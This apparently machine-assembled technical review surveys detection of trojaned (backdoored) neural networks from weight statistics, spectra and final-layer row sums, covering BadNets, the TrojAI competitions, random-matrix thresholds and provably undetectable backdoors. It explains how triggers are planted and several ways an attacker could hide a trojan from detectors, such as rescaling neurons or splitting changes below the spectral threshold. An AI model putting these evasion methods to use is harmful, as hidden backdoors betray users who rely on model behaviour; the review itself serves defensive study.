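# Detecting Trojaned Neural Networks from Weight Statistics, Spectra and Topological Features

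## Trojaned networks, weight matrices and how detectors are scored

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other input. People checking for a trojan usually have the trained network but don't know what the trigger looks like. One approach is to look for signs of a trojan in the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or in the way its neurons fire together. Researchers summarize these with hand-designed features, such as sums, norms, singular values and measures of shape, and check whether the results look abnormal. The main alternative, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that activates a trojan.

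### How a trojan gets in

The standard method for planting a trojan comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), and its simplest example is a classifier of handwritten digits. The clean network sorted small gray images into ten classes, the digits 0 to 9, with 99.5% accuracy. Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images and added one bright pixel to each copy in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every normal image. They gave the copies false labels, such as 2 for an image of a 7, then added them to the ordinary training data and retrained the network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on all the images, and the network can match the false labels on the marked copies only if the pixel overrides the digit.

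They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On clean images, the trojaned networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and sometimes slightly lower. On images with the pixel, the trojaned networks produced the attacker's chosen label, called the target class, at least 99.91% of the time. This percentage is the attack success rate. In another experiment, the trigger was a yellow square on a stop sign. The trojaned network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network.

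*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same elements in attacks on language models: a trigger, a changed label and normal behavior on clean data. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) sorts trojans into five families by whether the attacker works through the dataset, the model, individual neurons, software libraries or hardware. A trojan in a library or chip may leave the weights unchanged, in which case a detector that examines only weights would miss it.

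### What the buyer holds

Training is expensive, so people often leave it to someone else. Gu and colleagues consider a user who sends a network design to a contractor and gets back trained weights, and a user who downloads a trained network and adapts it to a new task. Both users can measure accuracy on their own test images, but a trojaned network passes this test because the images do not contain the trigger.

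The user generally cannot inspect the training data, but has every weight and can run the network on any input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a large US research program on trojan detection, says the program concentrated on finished models because users generally lack access to the training data.

Reese and colleagues write that nobody currently sees hidden triggers in the wild, and that the program's detection methods have found no coordinated attack in models from public repositories. Nearly everything known about detectors therefore comes from trojans that researchers planted, which matters when interpreting the results.

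### Layers as matrices

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b (the biases) and applies a simple function to each entry of the result. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's outputs are its neurons' activations.

A classifier's final layer has one row of weights per class. The digit network of Gu and colleagues has 512 neurons in its last hidden layer and ten classes, so its final weight matrix is 10 by 512. To score the class "2", the network multiplies each of the 512 activations by the matching weight in the row for "2", sums the products and adds a bias. The softmax function then converts the ten scores into probabilities. The sum of the weights in a class's row, called its row sum, is one of the simplest features a detector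 can use.

Image networks also contain convolution layers, whose weights do not come as a matrix. A convolution slides small filters across the image. In the digit network, the second convolution has 32 filters, each covering a 5-by-5 window in 16 input channels, so the weights form a block, or tensor, of 32 × 16 × 5 × 5 = 12,800 numbers. Applying matrix tools requires flattening the tensor, usually by writing each filter as a row of 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 numbers and stacking the rows into a 32-by-400 matrix.

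One could also write the same numbers as a 512-by-25 matrix, with a row for each 5-by-5 window. This rearrangement leaves the mean, maximum and sum of squares unchanged but changes the singular values, as Reese and colleagues point out. The 32-by-400 matrix has 32 singular values, while the 512-by-25 matrix has 25. Two papers that report "the singular values of a convolution layer" may therefore be measuring different things.

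### Singular values and norms

A matrix maps input vectors to output vectors and stretches some directions more than others. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps (1, 1), which has length √2, to (3, 9), which has length √90. The stretch is √90/√2 = √45, or about 6.71. A maps (1, −1) to (3, −1), a stretch of √10/√2 = √5, or about 2.24. The two inputs are at right angles, and so are their outputs. These inputs lie along the principal directions of A, and no input is stretched by more than √45 or less than √5.

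The two stretch factors are the singular values of A, and together they form its spectrum. The largest, 6.71, is the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, here √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, or about 7.07. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, since 45 + 5 = 50. The Frobenius norm measures the total size of a matrix, while the spectral norm measures the most the matrix can stretch any single direction. If A were the final layer of a two-class network, the row sums for the two classes would be 3 and 9.

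Papers name these quantities inconsistently. Reese and colleagues give the Frobenius formula under the heading "L2 norm", a name that many authors use for the spectral norm. They then define the stable rank of a matrix as its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared L2 norm, which would always equal 1 if the L2 norm were the Frobenius norm. The definition makes sense if "L2 norm" here means the spectral norm, which gives A a stable rank of 50/45, or about 1.11. Reese and colleagues also use "eigenvalues" loosely for singular values.

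### One network alone, or a reference set

A buyer with one network and nothing to compare it with can only compare its parts with each other. If nine of the ten row sums in the digit network lie close together and the tenth lies far away, the tenth class may be a trojan's target. But ten numbers make a small sample, clean networks have outliers too, and someone has to choose how far away a row sum must be to count as suspicious.

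The problem changes if the buyer also has a reference set, a collection of other networks labeled clean or trojaned. The buyer can then compute the same features for every network in the set and train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a particularly simple version of this approach in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They flatten all the weights of each network into a single vector, keep the most informative entries and fit a linear classifier.

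With a reference set of labeled networks, nobody needs to know in advance what a trojan looks like in the weights. But it is a strong assumption that such a set is available. Huster and colleagues treat the labeled networks as samples from one "model generation process", and the detector's accuracy holds for networks from that process. Someone who has downloaded a single model from an unknown source is unlikely to have a few hundred labeled networks from the same process.

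### The TrojAI program

Most large reference sets come from TrojAI, the program that Reese and colleagues describe. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored it. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, dates the first meeting for interested researchers to February 2019 and lists four lead research teams: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. The call for proposals, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), outlined a two-year program. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA added a second phase that also covered mitigation (removing a trojan from a network) and more kinds of models.

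The program ran as a series of competition rounds, each with its own task and models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built 19,264 models, roughly half of them trojaned. The models range from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The makers trained every network from scratch in some rounds and fine-tuned existing ones in others.

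A typical round had three sets of models. NIST published the training models with their labels, and teams used them to build detectors. NIST kept the test models on its own server, where each team's submitted software ran without internet access and returned the probability that each model contained a trojan. Because a team could submit about every twelve hours, it could gradually tune its detector to the test score. NIST could check for this with the third set, the holdout models.

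Over time NIST released fewer training models, to push the teams towards detectors that need less data:

| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | none |
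| Language model pretraining, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Language model instruction, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

The cut was planned from the start. The 2019 call outlined a stage with only three reference models, all clean. According to Reese and colleagues, some later rounds provided just one clean and one trojaned model. But in their own list of datasets, the only training set that small belongs to a mitigation round, and every detection round has at least 11 training models.

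### Two ways to score a detector

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability p that a network is trojaned, its penalty is −log(p) when the network is trojaned and −log(1 − p) when it is clean. The score is the average penalty, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.693. The U.S. Army Research Office set the target for each stage at half the score for guessing, which is 0.347 when half the models are trojaned. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, since the penalty for a clean network is 2.3 at p = 0.9 and infinite at p = 1.

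The other score, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

The two can disagree badly. Here are two invented detectors, each applied to the same four networks:

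| Network | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trojaned) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 (trojaned) | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 3 (clean) | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 4 (clean) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **AUC** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Cross-entropy** | 1.46 | 0.16 |

Both detectors rank the trojaned networks above the clean ones, so both have a perfect AUC. But detector A gives every network a high probability of being trojaned. Its penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 3.51 and 2.30, and their average is about twice the penalty for answering 0.5 every time. Milder versions occur in practice. In Round 16, a reinforcement learning task from August 2023, the main detector of Huster and colleagues had an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, no better than always answering 0.5.

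The early leaderboard listed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, according to its documentation, NIST's *Results*. Reese and colleagues report that early detectors often put a network on the correct side of 0.5 but chose the probability poorly. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to keep them away from 0 and 1. The program eventually made AUC its main metric, although the report's chapter on lessons learned describes a switch to using AUC and cross-entropy together.

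The change made sense for research because AUC measures only whether a feature separates the two groups. AUC is less useful to a buyer with one network, who needs to know, for example, that a score of 0.97 is not high for detector A.

### A signal from the trojan, or from the way the models were made?

Huster and colleagues tested whether trojaned image classifiers from Round 11 (September 2022) have larger weights than clean ones, as might be expected because a small trigger has to produce a large effect. The Frobenius norms of the two groups overlapped so heavily that a cutoff on them did no better than chance. However, a standard classifier given the separate norm of every weight tensor labeled 64% of unseen models correctly. The norms therefore contain some information about which models are trojaned, but not for the expected reason, and Huster and colleagues say they have no strong justification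 for why these features work.

In such cases, one explanation to rule out is that the detector responds to differences in how the models were produced, not to the trojan. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes the program that produces TrojAI's models in bulk from the user's settings for the type of poisoning, the network design, the training parameters and the number of models. Anything that differs between the clean and the trojaned production runs can affect the weights. Suppose the trojaned models get extra images, as in the recipe of Gu and colleagues, and therefore train for more steps, and that longer training makes the weights grow. A detector based on norms would then do well in the competition without responding to the trojan. It would flag a clean network that had been trained for longer, and could miss a trojan planted by another method.

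A difference like this, caused by how the test models were made rather than by the trojan, is a generation artifact. Selecting which models to keep could also create one. In the August 2023 question-answering round, the makers kept a trojaned model only if its trigger worked well enough, a filter that cannot apply to clean models.

Artifacts raise a detector's score, so they are much harder to notice than labeling errors, which tend to lower a good detector's score. NIST found such an error in Round 1 (image classification, June 2020), where a software bug had left four models labeled "poisoned" with no trigger in them. Holdout models don't protect against an artifact if they were produced by the same process as the training models, because they contain it too. NIST warns that leaderboard results apply only to the dataset in question and do not indicate the general quality of a detector.

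Any feature that separates clean from trojaned models may reflect the trojan or another difference between the two groups.

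## Why a trojan might or might not show in the weights

A trojan planted by training changes what the network computes, so it must change some of the weights. But a detector uses only summaries of the weights, and a given summary may change a lot, a little or not at all. How much it changes can partly be derived from the mathematics of networks, without training a test model.

### The target class's row in the final layer

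Fields, Samragh and colleagues argue in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) that a trojan should leave a mark in the final layer if its trigger works on images of every class. That layer computes the score of class k as w_k · h + b_k, where w_k is the class's row of weights, b_k is its bias and h is the vector of activations from the last hidden layer. Because of the ReLU, no entry of h is negative.

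For each training image, gradient descent compares p_k, the probability that the network gives to class k, with y_k, which is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others. It then updates each row:

new w_k = w_k + η (y_k − p_k) h

Here η is a small step size. The factor y_k − p_k is positive only for the labeled class. Since h has no negative entries, each weight in that class's row rises or stays the same, and each weight in the other rows falls or stays the same.

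Suppose a network has three classes, and an image of class 1 carries the trigger and the false label 3. The network gives the classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entries of h add up to 6, and η is 0.1. The three row sums then change by −0.48, −0.06 and +0.54. The changes always add up to zero because the probabilities and the entries of the label vector each add up to 1, so one row sum can rise only if at least one other falls.

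In clean training, only images of a class increase the weights in that class's row of the final layer. When a trigger works on images of every class, triggered images from the other classes also increase the weights in the target class's row. Fields and colleagues therefore expect that row to have a larger average weight than the others.

They also put the argument in terms of confidence. Let M be the margin by which a clean image of class i scores higher for i than for the target t, and let Δ be the change in h that the trigger causes. The trigger succeeds only if

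(w_t − w_i) · Δ > M

The biases cancel because they are the same with and without the trigger. The inequality must hold for every source class i, so a very confident network needs a large change.

A network with two classes, cat and dog, shows the effect. Its last hidden layer has a cat neuron, a dog neuron and a neuron that responds to the trigger. A clean cat gives activations h = (3, 0, 0), a clean dog gives (0, 3, 0), and a cat with the trigger gives (3, 0, 2). In the final layer's weight matrix, the cat row is (1, 0, 0) and the dog row is (0, 1, a), where a is the weight from the trigger neuron to the dog class. The cat with the trigger scores 3 as a cat and 2a as a dog, so the trojan works only if a is more than 1.5. With a = 2, the row sums are 1 for cat and 3 for dog.

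### Where the final-layer argument fails

The first version of the argument applies to more than trojans. At the start of training, a network with C classes gives each class a probability of about 1/C. If all images have similar total activation, the push on a class's row sum is proportional to n − N/C, where n is the number of images with that label and N is the total number of images. For example, if a training set has 1,000 images of each of the ten digits and an attacker adds 500 marked images labeled 2, the push is proportional to +450 on the row for 2 and −50 on every other row. These values would be the same if the 500 extra images were ordinary pictures of a 2. A clean class with many images may therefore also have a large row sum, a possibility that Fields and colleagues raise.

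The version about confidence does depend on the trigger, but it limits only the difference between two rows in the direction Δ. It doesn't require a large row sum, and there are at least three ways to avoid one.

An attacker can limit the trojan to one source class. Many of the digit trojans that Gu and colleagues planted did this, such as one that turned only a 7 into a 2. If the attacker marks 100 images of each source class, a trigger for one digit adds 100 images with the target label, while a trigger for all nine other digits adds 900. To stop the trigger from working on other digits, the attacker may also include marked images with correct labels, which push the target row down again. Fields and colleagues exclude these trojans by assuming that the trigger works on every class.

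The trigger can also make h look like an ordinary example of the target class. Suppose the earlier layers of the cat-and-dog network turn a marked cat into h = (0, 3, 0), the same as for a clean dog. The trojan is then entirely in the earlier layers, and the final layer needs no change, so both row sums can stay at 1.

Fields and colleagues assume instead that many features of the source class survive in h. This is plausible for a small patch that leaves the rest of the image visible, but less so if the attacker retrains the layers that extract the features. In Fields and colleagues' speech networks, the target row indeed rose less when the attack worked through an earlier layer.

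Finally, some networks have activations that can be negative. If the entries of h add up to a negative number, an image labeled with the target class lowers the target's row sum.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Rescaling the trigger neuron in the cat-and-dog network can also lower the row sum for dog while leaving the network's function exactly the same. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes it fire at 20 instead of 2. Dividing its outgoing weight by 10, from 2 to 0.2, then keeps the dog score of a marked cat at 4, but the row sum falls from 3 to 1.2.

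This rescaling symmetry exists because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for every positive c. Each hidden neuron can be rescaled separately, which changes norms and singular values too. For example, if a hidden layer has the weight matrix A from the earlier example, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 gives the rows (30, 0) and (4, 5). This raises the singular values from 6.71 and 2.24 to 30.27 and 4.95, and the Frobenius norm from 7.07 to 30.68. Dividing the matching column of the next layer's weight matrix by 10 then keeps the network's output the same for every input.

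Hidden neurons also have no natural order. Swapping the two neurons swaps the rows of A and the matching columns of the next layer, and again the function stays the same. This permutation symmetry affects weight features less. Reordering the rows of A doesn't change its singular values, because their squares depend only on the dot products between columns. By the same argument with rows and columns exchanged, reordering the columns doesn't change them either. Norms and the row sums of the final layer also stay the same.

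Eigenvalues are different. An eigenvalue of a square matrix is a number λ for which some nonzero vector x satisfies Ax = λx. Here is what happens to the eigenvalues of A:

| Matrix | Rows | Eigenvalues | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0), (4, 5) | 3 and 5 | 6.71 and 2.24 |
| Rows swapped | (4, 5), (3, 0) | 6.36 and −2.36 | 6.71 and 2.24 |
| Rows and columns swapped | (5, 4), (0, 3) | 3 and 5 | 6.71 and 2.24 |

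Reordering neurons preserves a weight matrix's eigenvalues only if its rows and columns are reordered in the same way. This happens in a recurrent layer because the layer connects a group of neurons to itself. In an ordinary hidden layer, the rows and columns belong to different groups of neurons, so one group can be reordered without the other. Reese and colleagues describe eigenvalues as a signature that reordering leaves intact, but they use the term loosely. For ordinary layers, this is true of singular values but not eigenvalues.

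Reordering is a bigger problem for detectors that read the weights position by position, since two networks with the same function can then look completely different. SRI International, one of the TrojAI teams, dealt with this by restricting its detector to functions that ignore the order of the neurons. The restriction also makes the detector much simpler. By the team's count, a general quadratic function of N inputs has N² + N + 1 coefficients (13 for three inputs), while one that ignores order has four. Fewer coefficients should help when there are few labeled networks to train on.

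A detector that ignores order can still be affected by rescaling. To prevent this, it could first scale each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate.

Norms can still be useful in practice despite rescaling. Networks from the same training procedure tend to have similar scales, so their norms can be compared. But an attacker who knows that a detector uses norms can change them after training without reducing the network's accuracy.

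### When a small change stands out from random weights

Singular values might still reveal a trojan if it changes a weight matrix in one particular direction, which there is some reason to expect. The update from a single training image is the error in the layer's outputs multiplied by the layer's inputs. This product is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one list of numbers. If the trigger adds roughly the same change Δ to every image, the updates that train the network to use Δ may add up to a nearly rank-one matrix.

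How strong does such a change have to be before it stands out? Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, give an exact answer for large random matrices. Take an n by m matrix of independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its singular values fill a continuous range that ends near

s(√n + √m)

Now add a rank-one matrix whose single nonzero singular value, its strength, is θ. If θ is at most s(nm)^(1/4), the largest singular value stays at the edge of the range. Above this threshold, one singular value leaves the range and settles near

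√((θ² + s²n)(θ² + s²m)) / θ

For n = m = 1,000 and s = 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, the edge is at 2 and the threshold is 1. The last formula becomes θ + 1/θ:

| Strength of the addition | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the added direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

The last column measures how well the top singular vector recovers the direction of the addition, where 1 is perfect. Below the threshold, the vector contains no information about that direction. These values are limits for very large matrices. With 1,000 rows and columns, the largest singular value of pure noise varies by about 0.01, so an addition of strength 1.1 would be hard to notice.

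An addition of strength 1.5 still shows in the largest singular value, though it would not show in the individual weights or the total size of the matrix. Spread evenly over the matrix, it changes each weight by only 0.0015, about a twentieth of the standard deviation of the noise, and raises the Frobenius norm from 31.62 to 31.66.

However, an attacker can easily evade the test in two ways. The first is to split the change into smaller ones. Three perpendicular additions of strength 0.87 have about the same combined Frobenius norm as one of 1.5, but each is below the threshold, so none appears in the spectrum. The second is to choose the addition based on the existing matrix, because the theorem assumes that the two are unrelated. An attacker can pick a unit vector v and replace the matrix X with X − 2(Xv)vᵀ, which reverses the sign of the matrix's response to v. In the example, this rank-one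 change has a strength of about 2, twice the threshold, but leaves every singular value unchanged.

### Trained weights are not random noise plus a trojan

The larger difficulty is that ordinary training also produces outliers. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) compared image classifiers before and after training. In one classifier, with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, the singular values of the second hidden layer followed the law for random matrices before training. After training, most stayed in a similar range, but a few were larger than any in the random matrix, and their vectors no longer looked random. The paper concludes that the network stores what it has learned mainly in these large singular values and their vectors.

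A large singular value in a trained network is a sign of learning, but a trojan is only one of the things a network can learn. The absence of outlying singular values doesn't rule out a trojan either. Thamm and colleagues point out that a network trained to imitate another whose weights are random can do so perfectly and still have weights that look random.

In language models the random part is harder to find. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined BERT, Pythia and Llama in *Small Singular Values Matter*. Some matrices had singular values both above and below the random range, while others stayed close to it. The pattern depended on the matrix's function and its position in the network. In Pythia, for example, a layer near the output had many more large singular values than a layer near the input. One cutoff for all the matrices in a model would therefore flag some types much more often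 than others.

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) counts the outliers in 11 pretrained models. On average, 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values of a query matrix in LLaMA-2-7B's attention layers were above the estimated random edge, so one more from a trojan would hardly be noticeable. Removing all the outliers from Mistral-7B's attention matrices cut its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense from 81% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

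The values below the edge also contained some useful information. When Dewage and colleagues removed an equal number of them, chosen at random, from LLaMA-2-7B, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 46% to 33%. A trojan below the edge would therefore be mixed in with other things the model has learned.

There may be no edge to measure from. According to *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), a random matrix has no edge if very large entries are common enough, and trained networks can resemble such matrices. Thamm and colleagues dispute part of this. In most of the networks they tested, the large singular values did not follow the power law that the heavy-tailed theory predicts. In both accounts, trained weights depart from the simple random model, so the threshold of s(nm)^(1/4) is at best a rough guide to when a trojan becomes visible.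 It fits better when the random part is known, or when someone can subtract the starting model and examine only the change.

### Does spare capacity hide a trojan?

Reese and colleagues argue that a trojan is easier to hide in a network that is much larger than its task requires. If a network needs all its weights for a hard task, a trojan has to change weights that the task depends on. In a large network with an easy task, the trojan can be placed in weights that the task doesn't need. It can also be made of many small changes that add up to a strong effect, while a small network would need a few large changes.

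This is an argument rather than a finding. Reese and colleagues show that detection gets worse as models grow, for one dataset and one type of trigger, but they caution against overinterpreting this result. A larger model has more weight features, and a detector with more features needs more labeled models to avoid overfitting. Different network designs are also hard to compare, because trojans may be easier to detect in some than in others of the same size.

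How well the argument works depends on the feature. Suppose the cat-and-dog network has ten trigger neurons instead of one, each firing at 2. The dog row now needs ten weights of just over 0.15 instead of one of just over 1.5. The largest added weight is a tenth as large, and the added weights contribute a tenth as much to the squared norm, but the row sum still rises by just over 1.5. Spreading the trojan out therefore hides it from a detector that looks for large weights, but not from one that sums the row.

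Singular values are in between. In the random model, a wider matrix with correspondingly smaller weights has the same threshold, so width alone does not hide a trojan. A trojan disappears from the spectrum only if it is spread over several directions or layers, each with a change below the threshold. A large network makes this possible, but ordinary training will not necessarily spread the trojan this way, since training on poisoned data does not penalize a concentrated trojan. An attacker who wants to hide the trojan can add such a penalty.

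### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can hide a trojan in certain simple networks from every possible weight feature at once, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their main construction uses a network with one hidden layer and two classes. Hidden neuron i computes

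cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

where x is the input, and g_i and b_i are random. Honest training draws the entries of g_i from a normal distribution and never changes them. It trains only the output weights, which combine the cosines into a score whose sign decides the class. This method is called random Fourier features.

The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data, but draws the vectors g_i from a slightly different distribution. For a secret vector ω, every g_i · ω is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding ω to any input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus whole turns that have no effect, and this reverses the cosine's sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Because every neuron's output changes sign, the score does too, and the input changes class. The change to the input is small because ω has few nonzero entries.

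To find the trojan, a detector would have to determine that the vectors g_i lie in thin layers along an unknown direction. This is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. Researchers have shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

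Anyone given a collection of vectors g_i can complete the training and get the finished network. An efficient test for trojaned networks would therefore also give an efficient test for the altered vectors, and by assumption no such test exists.

For these networks, the theorem rules out every efficient detector, including those that use row sums, norms, spectra or topological features. It holds even if the detector has the training data and the random numbers. A reference set doesn't help, because anyone can produce one by running the two training procedures, and the theorem covers detectors that do so. Checking that the seller ran the agreed program on the agreed data wouldn't help either, unless the buyer also controls the source of the random numbers.

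Goldwasser and colleagues have a second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, in which the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction with few nonzero entries. The extra variation must be too weak to push a singular value clearly outside the range expected for random weights, or a simple spectral test would detect it. The proof assumes that finding such a direction, a problem known as sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

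A third construction works for any classifier but hides the trojan only from people who cannot see inside the network. It adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise this component in the weights.

### Why ordinary poisoning may still be visible

Goldwasser and colleagues summarize their results as showing that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but they prove less than this for detectors that can read the weights. In both constructions that defeat such detectors, the attacker leaves the data alone and alters only the random numbers, and training never changes the hidden weights that contain the secret. In ordinary poisoning, gradient descent changes all the layers to fit the marked images, and the proof gives no reason to think these changes would look like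 random noise. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the data probably wouldn't produce an undetectable trojan, because earlier researchers had found spectral traces of such poisoning. They leave open whether their hidden trojans would survive further training by gradient descent.

Researchers also disagree about how much power the secret gives the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the change to the input as far smaller than the change needed to fool a classifier without a trojan. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out that in the cosine construction someone without the secret can efficiently do better than the attacker. If so, the trojan is impossible to detect but adds little to the network's existing weaknesses.

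### Later extensions

Later work covers a wider range of networks, though always with conditions. The main limit of the 2022 result, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), is that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) describe backdoors that work with any training method, as long as the seller then scrambles the finished network with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is extremely hard to understand. Honest sellers have to scramble their networks too, or the scrambling would give the attacker away. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and the technique is far too slow for real networks.

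Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. Their first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers can be trained freely, as long as they don't magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much. When the first layer has far fewer outputs than inputs, the honest and trojaned networks have almost the same distribution, so even these detectors could do little better than guess. However, this trojan lets the attacker change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, rather than force a chosen class.

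In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work against all attackers without some knowledge about them, except when the data can take very few values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific settings. A labeled reference set can supply knowledge about attackers, and so can a rule such as "look for a large row sum".

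According to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), defense against a randomly chosen trigger can be easier than learning the network's task, but it becomes impossible if the networks are complex enough to contain obfuscated programs. Large neural networks can in principle contain such programs, but this does not mean that training on poisoned data would ever produce one.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers and teaches it to the network only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

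Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together with the number of examples when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the secret was a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem. This result does not apply to the 2022 constructions, because their secret enters through the random numbers rather than the labels.

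However, Kaneko's defender has examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer usually lacks. The defender also wants to recover the trigger rule rather than find out whether a trojan exists. The theorem therefore does not settle whether an efficient test can detect ordinary poisoning from the weights alone.

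## Tests of the final layer in a single network

The least resource-intensive way to check a real network for ordinary poisoning is a test of its final layer, which Fields and colleagues introduced in 2021. They argued that a trigger that works on every class gives the target class an unusually large row sum in that layer's weight matrix. The test flags a network if its largest row sum lies too far from the others, and it identifies the class for that row as the target. It requires no images and no other networks.

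### Dixon's Q, step by step

Take a network with ten classes. Add up the weights in each row of the final layer and sort the ten sums:

−0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 2.1

Then divide the gap between the largest sum and its nearest neighbor by the range of all ten:

Q = (2.1 − 0.5) / (2.1 − (−0.4)) = 1.6 / 2.5 = 0.64

Fields and colleagues use the average weight of each row instead of the sum. This gives the same Q, because averaging divides the gap and the range by the same number.

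Wilfrid Dixon proposed this ratio around 1950 for spotting a single bad value in a small sample. Whether 0.64 is large depends on the values Q takes when there is no outlier. Verma and Quiroz-Ruiz, in *Critical values for six Dixon tests for outliers in normal samples*, simulated a million samples of each size from a normal distribution. With ten values, Q exceeded 0.412 in 5% of the samples and 0.526 in 1%. The tenth class is therefore an outlier even at the 1% level.

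Dixon's test has several versions, and the table of critical values has to match the ratio used. For eight to ten values, NIST's *Dixon Test* leaves the smallest value out of the range, which makes the ratio in the example 1.6/2.4, or 0.67. The 5% cutoff for that version is 0.478. Fields and colleagues give a cutoff of 0.468 for eight classes and call it 90% confidence, which is correct when testing for outliers at both ends. Their test is only for high outliers, so the same cutoff gives false alarms in about 5% of normal samples.

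### Results on the TrojAI image classifiers

The main trial used networks from TrojAI's Round 2 (August 2020). According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the round had 1,104 training models, half of them trojaned. The models sorted pictures of invented traffic signs into 5 to 25 classes. Triggers were either solid-colored polygons pasted onto the sign or Instagram filters that changed the whole image, and a trigger could attack one class, two classes or all of them.

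Fields and colleagues tested 502 clean and 174 trojaned models from seven network families, including ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. The 174 are about a third of the trojaned models in the round, roughly the share expected if they kept only models whose triggers attack every class, as their theory requires. If they did, the results don't cover the other two thirds.

In the examples they plotted, the weights in the target row had moved towards positive values, which raises the row sum. In one network, the whole distribution had shifted slightly to the right. In two others, a cluster of small positive weights had replaced some of the negative ones.

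For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned networks and falsely flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to 0.492 cut the false alarms to 1% and raised the misses to 8%.

Trojans triggered by filters were harder to detect. The test had to flag 45% of the clean networks to miss only about 5% of these trojans, and it missed 20% when it flagged 4% of the clean networks. The paper's text reports 2% missed and 9% false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but its table gives 16.3% missed at that false-alarm rate. The headline claim of 98% detection with under 4% false alarms holds only for the polygons.

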